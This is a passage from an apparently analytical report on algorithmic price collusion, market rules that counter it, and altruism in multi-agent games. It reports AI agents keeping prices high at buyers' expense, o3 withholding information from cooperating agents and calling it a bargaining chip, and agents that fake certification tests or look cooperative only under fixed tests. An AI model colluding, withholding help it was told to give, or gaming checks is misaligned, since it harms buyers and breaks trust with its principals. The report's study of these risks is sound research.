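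Programs earned little more than the competitive profit if they couldn't remember past prices or gave little weight to the future. This fits the folk theorem, which explains collusion through threats, better than it fits the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza found among programs without memory.

### Whether the programs had learned enough

Critics suspect that many findings of collusive pricing come from poor learning. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites work by den Boer and colleagues and by Abada and Lambin showing that seemingly collusive prices can arise when programs explore too little. A program that has rarely tried a lower price may not have learned that undercutting is profitable. If that is the cause, better learning would lower prices, but it wouldn't help if the programs have correctly learned that rivals would retaliate.

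Too little exploration doesn't seem to explain most of what Calvano and colleagues found. They calculated how much each program could have gained by switching to the best strategy against its trained rival. In the version they studied most closely, neither program could have gained anything in about half the sessions, and the average loss from not switching was only 0.2%. The profit gain also tended to be larger when the programs explored a lot.

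The programs' slowness is a more serious problem. With middling settings, they took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would be 97 years for a seller that changed its price every hour. Calvano and colleagues note that prices start to rise much earlier, but a firm would still have to tolerate a long period of partly random pricing, which a competitor could exploit.

Some evidence from real markets suggests that the problem isn't confined to simulations. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins in local markets with two firms rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. But we can't tell from margins alone whether the software had learned to retaliate.

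### Language models in the same market

A language model needs far fewer than 850,000 rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set the sellers' prices for 300 rounds. Each copy received the prices from the previous 100 rounds, along with its own sales, profits and notes. Neither was told the demand formula or that its rival was a program.

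The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs for each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first also told the model not to take actions "which undermine profitability". The second encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Average prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's. When the researchers asked, models with the first prompt also answered that undercutting increases sales, so they already had this information.

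The models set high prices partly to avoid price wars. When Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of finished runs and replaced a model's notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, the model set substantially higher prices. GPT-5.2, a newer model, also set high prices, so the result doesn't seem specific to GPT-4.

It is less clear that the models' predictions of harmful retaliation were correct. Garra reports Fish and colleagues' estimate for the first prompt, which is that when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, a model cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round, and about half of each reduction carried over to the following one. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.61 for a single round. By the demand formula above, that seller gains about 11% of a round's profit and later loses only about 6% because of the rival's response, so undercutting would be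 profitable. This is only suggestive, because an average response to mostly small price changes may understate how a model would react to a large cut. A forced price cut, like the one Calvano and colleagues used, would be a better test.

### Sellers that want or see different things

In most of these studies, the sellers were copies of one program. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept the same market but used sellers that differed from one another. The main model was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and each condition was run ten times for up to 1,000 rounds.

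| Two sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% |
| Both concerned only with the current round | about 0% |
| One patient, one concerned only with the current round | 10% |
| Both patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Patient language model and a trained Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Patient language model and a trained Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
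| Both patient, one with a smaller model | 21% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ in patience, information or type of algorithm. The Q-learner results also support one of the critics' doubts, because those programs had learned to price against another Q-learner and their strategies did not sustain high prices against a new kind of rival.

A check with the closed model GPT-5-mini, using only five runs per condition, gave weaker support. Two patient sellers charged 57% above the competitive level. This fell to 36% when one seller cared only about the current round, and to 42% when one couldn't see its rival's prices. Both figures were still higher than the roughly 31% above the competitive level that a monopolist would charge.

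Keppo and colleagues also report that adding sellers breaks up collusion, with prices 11% above the competitive level for four sellers and 3% for five. They calculate both percentages from 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The table instead uses a separate benchmark for each number of sellers, calculated from the demand formula.

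| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Observed price | Share of the way to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% |

Four sellers therefore charged about 23% above their competitive price, about the same markup as two sellers. Collusion weakens with four or five sellers but doesn't disappear. The five-seller figure probably understates prices, because it is the lowest price in the final round. Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price of 2.00, but a language model might choose such a round number anyway.

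### Markets of mixed models

Lee tested a different kind of variety by changing which models ran the sellers. Four sellers, running on inexpensive models from four developers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model), competed for 200 rounds with a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' first prompt. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each. The table shows eight of them, using the profit gain Δ that Calvano and colleagues introduced. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

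| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

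Which model the sellers used made a very large difference under identical rules. Mixing models had no clear effect. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The market with one of each model was the most competitive mixture in the table, while Gemini and Claude together colluded more than either did alone. This is compatible with Keppo and colleagues' experiment, in which a smaller model didn't disrupt collusion, but a seller with a different aim, less information or a different kind of algorithm did. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* also found that pairs of models from different developers divided markets about as much as identical pairs.

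Sellers can have a low profit gain because they charge too much rather than because they compete. The four GPT sellers charged so much that they earned less than competitive firms would, and their prices never stopped drifting. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00, which earned them less than half the competitive profit and left buyers worse off than under a monopoly.

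Even the successful collusion in these markets doesn't look much like the threats that Calvano and colleagues found. After round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the round after a rival undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. Yet a seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the other three kept theirs would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. Prices may have stayed high mainly because no seller tried a large cut, which resembles the critics' explanation for Q-learners.

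Better software might find the opportunity, but that wouldn't necessarily help buyers. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek charged an average of 6 cents less and earned more. It had little to gain from going lower, because Gemini's prices stayed high.

### When the cheapest seller gets every buyer

Market structure can also favour competition. In the market described so far, a seller that undercuts the monopoly price by the most profitable amount raises its profit by about 22%. If buyers always choose the cheapest product, even a tiny cut roughly doubles the seller's profit.

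In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied such a market by running every pairing of seven standard learning programs, including each program against itself, for 10 million rounds. Prices ended near the competitive level in 25 of the 28 pairings. The clearest exception was UCB, a program that adds a bonus to the estimated payoff of actions it has tried less often. Two copies of UCB kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed.

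This looks like good evidence that market rules can constrain many kinds of learner. But the programs were slow to settle unless they could use the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned. Two programs that did this settled within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that learned only from their own profits took a median of 600,000.

Language models gave mixed results in the same market. When they saw the full price history and chose a new price every round, as in Fish and colleagues' experiment, they could keep prices high. In another set-up, each model saw only a summary of its own past profits and chose a set of probabilities, which the software used to draw prices for the next 25 rounds. Two such sellers moved towards competition. The set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but it shows that a regulator can't predict prices from the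 rules and the name of the model alone.

When Bichler and colleagues mixed different set-ups, one seller sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it. Prices never settled at a single level, but they could stay above cost for both sellers.

*Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2024) tests a similar rule for public contracts, which go to the lowest bidder. Its reinforcement-learning bidders choose between a fair bid and an inflated one. In a simple case with two equal firms and a 30% mark-up, each firm gets 0.25 if both bid fairly and 0.325 if both inflate. If only one bids fairly, it gets 0.5 and the other gets nothing.

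Sadoune and colleagues found that this rule generally resists tacit coordination, but not always. Once bidders started to coordinate, the coordination tended to reinforce itself. The model allows only two possible bids, so it leaves out the gradual price rises and small undercuts seen in the pricing experiments.

### Changing the auction format

Auctions allow a more direct test because researchers can run the same learners under different rules. As Fish and colleagues recount, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) found that Q-learning bidders collude in first-price auctions but learn to bid honestly in second-price auctions.

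The opposite change helps Kolumbus and Nisan's multiplicative-weights bidders, as described earlier.

| Learner | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Bids stay too low | Honest bidding |
| Multiplicative weights | Price near the competitive level | Price stays too low |

So a seller who doesn't know which learners will take part can't use this evidence to choose the better format. Even with Q-learners, the second-price auction doesn't always prevent collusion. Banchio and Mantegazza's advertisers sometimes learned to divide up the keywords in second-price auctions. Language models need separate tests too. Fish and colleagues found that their pricing results carried over to first-price auctions, where the models again weren't told to collude.

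Banchio and Skrzypacz also tried telling bidders, after each first-price auction, the lowest bid that would have won. This made the auctions more competitive. To see why, suppose two bidders each value an item at 10 and both bid 2. Each wins half the time and earns 4 on average. A bid of 3 would always win and earn 7, but a Q-learner normally learns this only by bidding 3. If it is told that any bid above 2 would have won, it can calculate the gain without experimenting. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that this kind of feedback prevents spontaneous coupling.

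### Information that helps both competition and collusion

Revealing the winning threshold fixes a mistake, but it doesn't remove the long-run reason to keep bids low. Patient bidders might even use it to check on each other. Keppo and colleagues' model shows how much this can matter. Suppose colluding firms notice a deviation with probability ρ and then compete forever. Each firm prefers to collude if its discount factor δ satisfies

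δ ≥ (gain from deviating once) / (gain from deviating once + ρ × loss per round from competition).

Hiding information makes collusion harder. In the two-firm Cournot market, the threshold rises from 0.53 to 0.69 if the firms notice only half of all deviations, and to 0.92 if they notice one in ten.

In Keppo and colleagues' simulations, language models colluded less when one seller couldn't see its rival's past prices. But in Bichler and colleagues' simulated market, standard programs reached competitive prices fastest when they could use their rival's prices. A rule about what sellers can see may therefore help buyers when sellers use one kind of learner and harm them when sellers use another.

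An auctioneer can sometimes separate the two effects by telling each bidder the lowest bid that would have won, without naming the rival or publishing a full history of bids. With only two bidders, this hides little because that amount reveals the other's bid.

### Rewarding sellers that cut prices

An online platform can raise the payoff from undercutting by showing cheaper sellers to more buyers. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), cited by Keppo and colleagues, found that this steering can destabilise collusion among Q-learning sellers.

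The simplest version, in which the platform shows buyers only the cheapest seller and splits them equally if prices are tied, still leaves room for collusion. Without this rule, sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market that respond to any price cut by competing forever can sustain the monopoly price if their discount factor, δ, is at least about 0.4. With the rule, two colluding sellers each get half the monopoly profit, while one that undercuts slightly takes nearly all of it for a round and earns nothing afterwards. Collusion then requires a δ of at least 0.5, which is still well below the 0.95 used for the programs in Calvano and colleagues' study.

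Johnson and colleagues found in simulations that Q-learners could also share the profits by taking turns being the cheapest. Rules that depended on past prices and treated sellers differently broke up this rotation and lowered prices. To use such rules, a platform needs a record of past prices and the authority to favour one seller over another. Unlike a fixed fine, these rules also affect who sells to whom, so a platform that sells its own products might misuse them.

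### Damages and instructions

Garra's experiment with warnings, damages and a third seller, described earlier, used both of Fish and colleagues' prompts, so it also shows how much the prompt's wording matters under each rule. The table's index is like the profit gain but measures prices, with 0 as the competitive price and 1 as the monopoly price.

| Condition | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
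| No regulation | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Written warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Without regulation, changing the prompt lowered the index by 0.74, more than damages did. But damages cut the difference between the prompts to 0.17, so prices depended much less on how each firm had worded its instructions, which is what a regulator who can't inspect every prompt needs. The sellers didn't know the formula and saw only their profits after damages. Their notes showed no clear sign that they had noticed a penalty, so a payoff rule can apparently work on language models that don't know it exists.

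The third seller lowered prices further, but it also changed the market's demand. Each figure in the table is an average of only seven runs.

Instructions can be just as powerful. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, their price fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. At that price, only slightly above cost, each seller would earn about a tenth of the competitive profit. A firm would have a strong reason to delete such an instruction, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that regulators could verify it. Damages don't have this weakness, because a firm can't remove them by editing its prompt.

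### Evidence that would favour each side

The experiments suggest a real risk that learning agents will settle on harmful strategies, but they can't show how common this is. Researchers chose most of these markets to test whether collusion was possible, so they usually have few sellers, stable demand and no new competitors. Surveys of real markets would be more informative, especially if they recorded which software each firm used and what data it had access to.

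The case for mechanism design would be much stronger if one rule, fixed in advance, kept prices competitive whether they were set by Q-learners, no-regret learners or several families of language models. The rule would have to work under different prompts and for far more than 300 rounds. The test should also let firms replace or retrain their programs once they know the rule, since real firms would do so. Damages that grow with the overcharge seem the best candidate, because they change payoffs directly and have already made one model less sensitive to its prompt.

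If that rule worked for some learners and failed for others, as the choice of auction format does, the case for regulating the learning programs themselves would be stronger. To test whether the failures came from mistakes or from threats, researchers could force one seller to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, and then give all the sellers full information about what other prices would have earned. If prices then fell, that would point to a mistake. If prices stayed high and rivals punished the cut severely enough to make it unprofitable, better learning alone would be unlikely to help.

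A third possible result is that a rule works at first but loses its effect as firms adapt. If regulators could then restore competition by revising the rule, this would favour continued enforcement. None of these market experiments lets firms redesign their software in response to a rule and then lets a regulator respond, so they don't yet show whether a rule would keep working once firms tried to get around it.

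## Whether concern for others is a dependable correction

The sellers in the pricing experiments mostly pursued their own profit. Huang and colleagues propose that each agent instead pursue its own payoff plus λ times the group's total payoff. In the hidden-effort example, a λ above one half was enough to stop the shirking. Whether the same correction helps elsewhere depends on who belongs to the group.

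### Whose welfare counts

Suppose each firm in the Cournot market cares about the two firms' joint profit as well as its own. Each unit earns 60 minus total output, so the first firm maximises

(60 − q₁ − q₂)q₁ + λ(60 − q₁ − q₂)(q₁ + q₂).

At its best output, a slightly larger q₁ no longer changes this sum, so 60 − 2q₁ − q₂ + λ(60 − 2q₁ − 2q₂) = 0. The firms are identical, so both produce the same quantity q, and the condition becomes 60 − 3q + λ(60 − 4q) = 0. This gives

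q = 60(1 + λ)/(3 + 4λ).

If the firms count buyers too, W is joint profit plus consumer surplus. With Q for total output, that is (60 − Q)Q + Q²/2, and one more unit adds 60 − Q to it. The condition is now 60 − 3q + λ(60 − 2q) = 0, so

q = 60(1 + λ)/(3 + 2λ).

Both formulas are this report's own calculation. They start from the same output and move in opposite directions.

| λ | Output per firm, counting only firms | Price | Output per firm, counting buyers too | Price |
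|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 64 | 22.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 17.1 | 65.7 | 24 | 52 |
| 2 | 16.4 | 67.3 | 25.7 | 48.6 |
| Very large | 15 | 70 | 30 | 40 |

The same concern for others that reduces shirking can therefore worsen collusion. A λ of 1 would make the software agents work hard. Between firms that care about each other but not about buyers, it costs buyers 212 per round and earns the firms an extra 82. The firms don't need threats or repeated meetings to keep prices up, because the lower output is now the equilibrium of a single round.

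An agent can't tell from the participants' payoffs alone whether concern for the other participants will do good or harm. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, analyse a shared resource from which each user takes a share s and gets s × (1 − the total taken). A Cournot firm's profit has the same form, q × (60 − total output). Concern for the other participants leads to restraint in both games. That restraint protects the resource in the first game but raises prices for consumers in the second, so the agent also needs to know who is affected outside the game.

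Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, gives a general reason to expect agents to deliver more of whatever they are told to care about. The paper studies symmetric games with continuous choices, in which everyone gives the same weight to some social payoff. If an equilibrium is stable, meaning roughly that each player has a reason to move back when everyone drifts slightly away, a small increase in that weight either raises the social payoff or leaves it unchanged. In Milchtaich's example of a Cournot market with two equilibria, more concern for the other firm raises profits at the stable equilibrium and lowers them at the unstable one.

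### How much concern a game needs

Apt and Schäfer define a game's selfishness level as the smallest λ at which some equilibrium without randomising gives the players their highest possible total. In a game with one best outcome, the level is the largest ratio of a player's gain to the group's loss among all the deviations from that outcome that would benefit the player who makes them. It is 0.5 in the hidden-effort example. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, shirking raises an agent's payoff by 2 and lowers the group's total by 1, so the level is 2.

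A larger group can raise or lower the level. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives every other player 2. The level is 1 for two players but only about 0.06 for ten, because each act of cooperation helps nine others instead of one. In a public goods game, players pay into a pot that is doubled and split equally. The level then rises from 0.5 with four players to 0.8 with ten, because each contributor gets back a smaller share of a fixed benefit.

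The level is finite for these games, the traveller's dilemma, and every finite game with a potential function, including traffic games with a finite number of drivers. It is infinite for Cournot competition, price competition between firms, and the shared resource. In the two-firm market, a firm that raises its output from 15 to 15 + ε gains 15ε − ε², while joint profit falls by only ε². The ratio of gain to loss is 15/ε − 1, which is 14 for one extra unit, 149 for a tenth of a unit, and grows without limit as ε shrinks. The same problem arises when buyers are counted. At the efficient output of 30 each, a firm that cuts back by ε gains about 60/ε times as much as everyone together loses.

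When the firms count buyers, a λ of 1 raises total surplus from 1,600 to 1,728, out of a possible 1,800. The firms still can't reach the exact optimum, but a moderate amount of concern removes almost two-thirds of the loss. I therefore think Apt and Schäfer are too pessimistic when they interpret an infinite selfishness level as meaning that players can't achieve cooperation through concern for others.

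A finite level can also give too optimistic a picture, because it only guarantees that at least one good equilibrium exists. Agents that care about each other may still settle on a bad one.

### When altruism slows traffic

Traffic games show how bad that can be. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, restate a theorem by Caragiannis and co-authors about games in which delays rise linearly with the number of users. Each driver gives weight α to everyone's total delay and 1 − α to its own. The total delay in the worst equilibrium can then be as high as

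(5 + 4α)/(2 + α)

times the lowest possible total. This is 2.5 for selfish drivers and 3 for completely altruistic ones. The best equilibrium tends to improve, since Chen and colleagues' upper limit on its ratio falls from 2 to 1.

The example of the three drivers described earlier helps explain the rise. When all three take their long routes, a selfish driver loses nothing by switching alone, so it might switch by chance, and the others would then follow. But the first switch raises the total delay from 15 to 16, because it delays one of the others. A completely altruistic driver therefore keeps to its long route, and the group never reaches the short routes, where the total is 6.

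Chen and colleagues get the ratio of 3 by making three of the six roads twice as slow. The total delay is then 27 when all drivers take their long routes and 9 when they all take their short ones. A selfish driver would leave its long route because switching cuts its own delay from 9 to 8. An altruist has no reason to switch, because the total delay would still be 27.

Huang and colleagues exclude such games because, like the protocol example, they aren't social dilemmas. This is reasonable for their theorem, but a developer can't assume that agents will face only social dilemmas.

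The altruists have difficulty because each takes the others' bad choices as given. In *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, Bilò and Vinci remove this difficulty by having someone publicly announce an optimal set of routes. Each driver then considers its own actual delay and the delay it would add for others if they followed the announced routes. If drivers weigh the two equally, every equilibrium is optimal. In the three-driver example, a driver on its long route counts its own delay of 5 plus 3 for the announced routes it obstructs, a total of 8, compared with only 5 if it switches.

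However, if the weight on others exceeds about 0.71, the worst case is again worse than with selfish drivers, and at a weight of 1 it has no limit. A mechanism designer also has to compute and announce the routes.

Mixing altruistic and selfish drivers can also cause more delay than having only selfish ones. In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) models a very large number of drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic. Some are altruistic (such as benevolent self-driving cars) and others are selfish. If all were altruistic, traffic would be optimal. When the two groups mix and delays are linear, total delay can be up to 1.5 times the total if everyone were selfish. The worst case occurs when the groups are equal in size, and the harm shrinks towards zero as either group disappears.

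The following example uses the same principle and comes close to that limit. Suppose 500 altruistic and 500 selfish drivers can all use a main road, which takes 1 minute for every 25 cars on it. The altruists' only alternative always takes 39 minutes, and the selfish drivers' only alternative always takes 20 minutes.

| | Main road | Altruists' alternative | Selfish drivers' alternative | Average time |
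|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half altruistic | 500 selfish cars, 20 minutes | 500 cars, 39 minutes | Empty | 29.5 minutes |
| All selfish | 500 cars, 20 minutes | Empty | 500 cars, 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

With 500 cars on the main road, one more car would spend 20 minutes there and delay the others by a total of 20 minutes. The altruists therefore take the 39-minute road to avoid delaying them. Selfish drivers take the space they leave on the main road, although those drivers had an equally quick alternative.

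Brown points out that tolls equal to the delay each driver causes have the same weakness if some drivers ignore them. Sandholm's tolls work by making selfish drivers act as altruists would, so partial coverage is a problem for rules as well as dispositions. Altruism is safer in simpler networks. Brown reports that it never increases congestion when drivers choose among parallel roads that are open to everyone. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, look for the conditions under which altruists are sure to help in a wider class of networks.

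### Selfish agents among caring ones

In the traffic example, the altruists bear all the harm that comes from mixing altruistic and selfish agents. Huang and colleagues warn that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless agents can prove their disposition to their partners.

In the hidden-effort game, a lone slacker gets 5 and leaves its partner with 1. Suppose agents meet at random and a fraction x of them care enough to work hard for anyone. On average, a caring agent earns 1 + 3x and a selfish one earns 2 + 3x, which is 1 more whatever the value of x. If users keep switching to the agents that earn more, the caring ones disappear, and everyone ends up with 2 instead of 4. CoopEval's selection results are consistent with this, since cooperation took over only where a mechanism supported it.

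Selection doesn't disfavor every kind of concern for others. The table shows the outcomes in the two-firm market when firm A has a λ of 1 and firm B is selfish.

| What firm A cares about | Outputs of A and B | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own profit only | 20 and 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Both firms' profits as well | 12 and 24 | 288 | 576 |
| Both firms and buyers as well | 30 and 15 | 450 | 225 |

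A firm that cares about its rival cuts its output, and the rival takes its customers. If the firm cares about buyers instead, it produces more and its rival produces less. When both firms care about buyers, each earns 288, more than the 225 a firm would get if it alone were selfish. Owners in this market would therefore do better with agents that care about buyers, and buyers would benefit too. This result depends on firms choosing quantities and responding to each other. Where sellers choose prices, a little concern for a rival can raise a seller's profit, because keeping its own price up encourages the rival to do the same.

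Huang and colleagues suggest certification as the remedy. A certificate alone wouldn't protect the caring software agents, because an agent with a λ above one half works hard even for a partner it knows to be selfish. The agent must also be able to avoid uncertified partners or stop caring about them.

Suppose caring agents work hard only for certified partners, and a fraction f of selfish agents obtain a certificate by deception. By my calculation, caring agents then earn more than selfish ones on average if they make up more than f/(2(1 − f)) of the population. This threshold is about 6% if one selfish agent in ten fools the test, and 50% if half do. But the selfish agents that fool the test earn the most, so selection would also favour better deception.

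If programs could read each other's source code, they wouldn't need to rely on a certificate. An owner could submit a program that works hard only if its partner's program is an exact copy. If both owners do this, neither can gain by submitting a different program, because the other program would then slack. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium, and it works even if the owners are selfish.

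But requiring an exact match is fragile, because even a harmless difference between two programs ends cooperation. A looser test requires predicting what the other program will do. This is hard when that program is a language model, because nobody can reliably infer its behaviour from its weights, and a private prompt could change that behaviour after the test. Each firm would also have to reveal how its agent negotiates.

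Conditional cooperation requires less disclosure. An agent in the hidden-effort game can tell from its own payoff that its partner slacked, and it can respond by slacking from then on. A selfish partner then does better by working hard, as long as the chance of another round is at least one third. But a partner that can return under a new name could slack and collect 5 every time.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that selection can favour cooperation when partners meet repeatedly, recognise each other, and can build reputations and punish defectors before the damage accumulates. But AI agents, they note, often meet anonymously or through intermediaries, and developers can retrain them or deploy them in ways that hide who is responsible.

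Certification, code inspection and conditional cooperation all depend on rules. Someone has to run the certification tests, check that owners run the programs they disclosed, and keep agents' identities stable.

### Whose side an agent is on

Owners may not want a prosocial agent. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, argue that an agent acting for somebody must put that person's interests first. Someone who gives an agent access to their bank account doesn't want it to donate the money, however good the cause.

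The conflict is easy to measure in the λ model. When an agent gives up 1 of its user's money so that another member of the group gains g, the value of its goal changes by −1 + λ(g − 1). With a λ of one half, it makes the transfer whenever g is more than 3. The same trade-off makes it work hard in the software project, where effort leaves it 1 worse off and its partner 3 better off. A user might welcome this within a joint project but is unlikely to want the agent to do the same for every stranger it meets.

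Wyse and colleagues prefer to let self-interested agents bind themselves by contract. They consider promises alone not credible, since anyone can start or shut down an AI agent at will and it may have no lasting reputation to protect. In their test, two copies of a language model cross a board of coloured squares, spending a chip of the matching colour for each move. The agents can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but can break those promises unless they have negotiated an enforced contract. Across six models and 80 boards, they found that such contracts could improve joint results beyond what ordinary trading achieved. Contracts help where a judge can check what the agents did, as on the board, but they do not solve the problem of hidden effort.

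### Models that don't help when helping is free

It is also uncertain how far developers can count on language models to act on concern for a group. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested models in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of one model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required several pieces of information held by other agents. Agents could request and send any number of pieces without penalty, and a sender kept its own copy. The prompt told all of them to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate. The ceiling was 204 tasks, the number completed by simple programs that always asked for information, answered requests and submitted their work.

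The researchers ran each of eight models five times. To find out why a model fell short, they also automated its requests in one condition and its replies in another. A third condition added step-by-step instructions, and a fourth added a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, while a completed task paid $10,000. The table gives the tasks completed by six of the models as a percentage of the ceiling.

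| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Replies automated | Instructions | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |

OpenAI's o3 clearly withheld help. Its work was nearly perfect when the system answered requests on its behalf, but it did very little when it had to answer them itself. About 39% of its recorded private thoughts mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and it described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". The rate was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

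Yadav and colleagues draw the same conclusion about o3-mini, but on weaker evidence. In the normal condition, o3-mini answered 95% of requests. When the system made the requests for it, which should have helped, its score fell from 50% to 17%. The automated requests may have changed its behavior, for example by overwhelming it.

The data also don't support the title's suggestion that more capable models cooperate less. The correlation between a model's general ranking and its score was 0.16, and eight models are too few to establish a trend in either direction. All eight date from 2025, so the figures may not describe current models.

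The bonus's effect is the most relevant result for mechanism design. The agents lost nothing by sending information, so any payment gave even a selfish agent a reason to send it. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, a larger gain than detailed instructions produced, but the instructions helped GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 more than the bonus did. Huang and colleagues want concern for others to make up for what incentives miss, but here the prompt failed to produce that concern and a small incentive made up for its absence.

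Telling agents to care about the group doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in every setting. Huang and colleagues' prompts worked far better than Yadav and colleagues', but Huang's agents played one-shot games and had a table showing everyone's payoffs. Yadav's agents had to keep applying a general goal over 20 rounds while a public board displayed each agent's own revenue. When the researchers hid the board, public messages and the agents' earlier thoughts, GPT-5-mini's output rose by 49% and o3's by 22%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%.

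### Training concern into agents

Training might produce more reliable concern for others than a prompt does. Huang and colleagues cite Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018), who found, using reinforcement learning, that prosocial agents did better than selfish ones in stag hunts. This is encouraging, but a stag hunt is an easier case than a prisoner's dilemma because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, and concern for others only has to steer learners towards it. In a prisoner's dilemma, that concern has to keep outweighing the private gain from defecting, and any later training for profit would push learners back towards defection.

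Trivedi and colleagues doubt that the usual way of developing AI will produce cooperation at all. They call it solipsistic because developers train a model on fixed data, reward models and tests, as if the world didn't react to it. Once the model is deployed, people, institutions and other programs adapt to it. The harder it exploits a pattern, the more reason they have to change that pattern. In one of their scenarios, booking agents learn to make phantom restaurant reservations for their users, and the restaurants' agents respond by overbooking. Each program does its job well, yet fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get a meal.

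They use "cooperation" to mean how a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones, which is different from giving weight to other people's payoffs. The three altruistic drivers stuck on their long routes care a lot about others but still fail to cooperate in this sense. A way to agree on routes would help them where a larger λ would not.

One objection is that a capable enough model could predict how others will react. Trivedi and colleagues reply that large-scale deployment creates situations unlike any in the training data, that people change their behaviour when they know a system is predicting it, and that there are too many possible joint reactions to model. They add that even correct predictions wouldn't give a system the right to impose an outcome on people who had no say in it.

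These arguments make a good case against relying on prediction alone, but they don't establish how unlikely cooperation is. The paper reports no experiment comparing agents trained in isolation with agents trained among others. Some of its own examples suggest that training agents together isn't enough. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs learned entirely by interacting with each other, and they learned to keep prices high for buyers.

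Their proposal for testing is more useful. They want developers to evaluate a model among partners that change their strategies in response to it, because a model can learn to look cooperative on a fixed test and behave differently afterwards. Any certificate of prosociality would likewise be of little use to a partner unless it came from tests in which other agents tried to exploit the model, and in which its cooperation sometimes harmed people outside the group.
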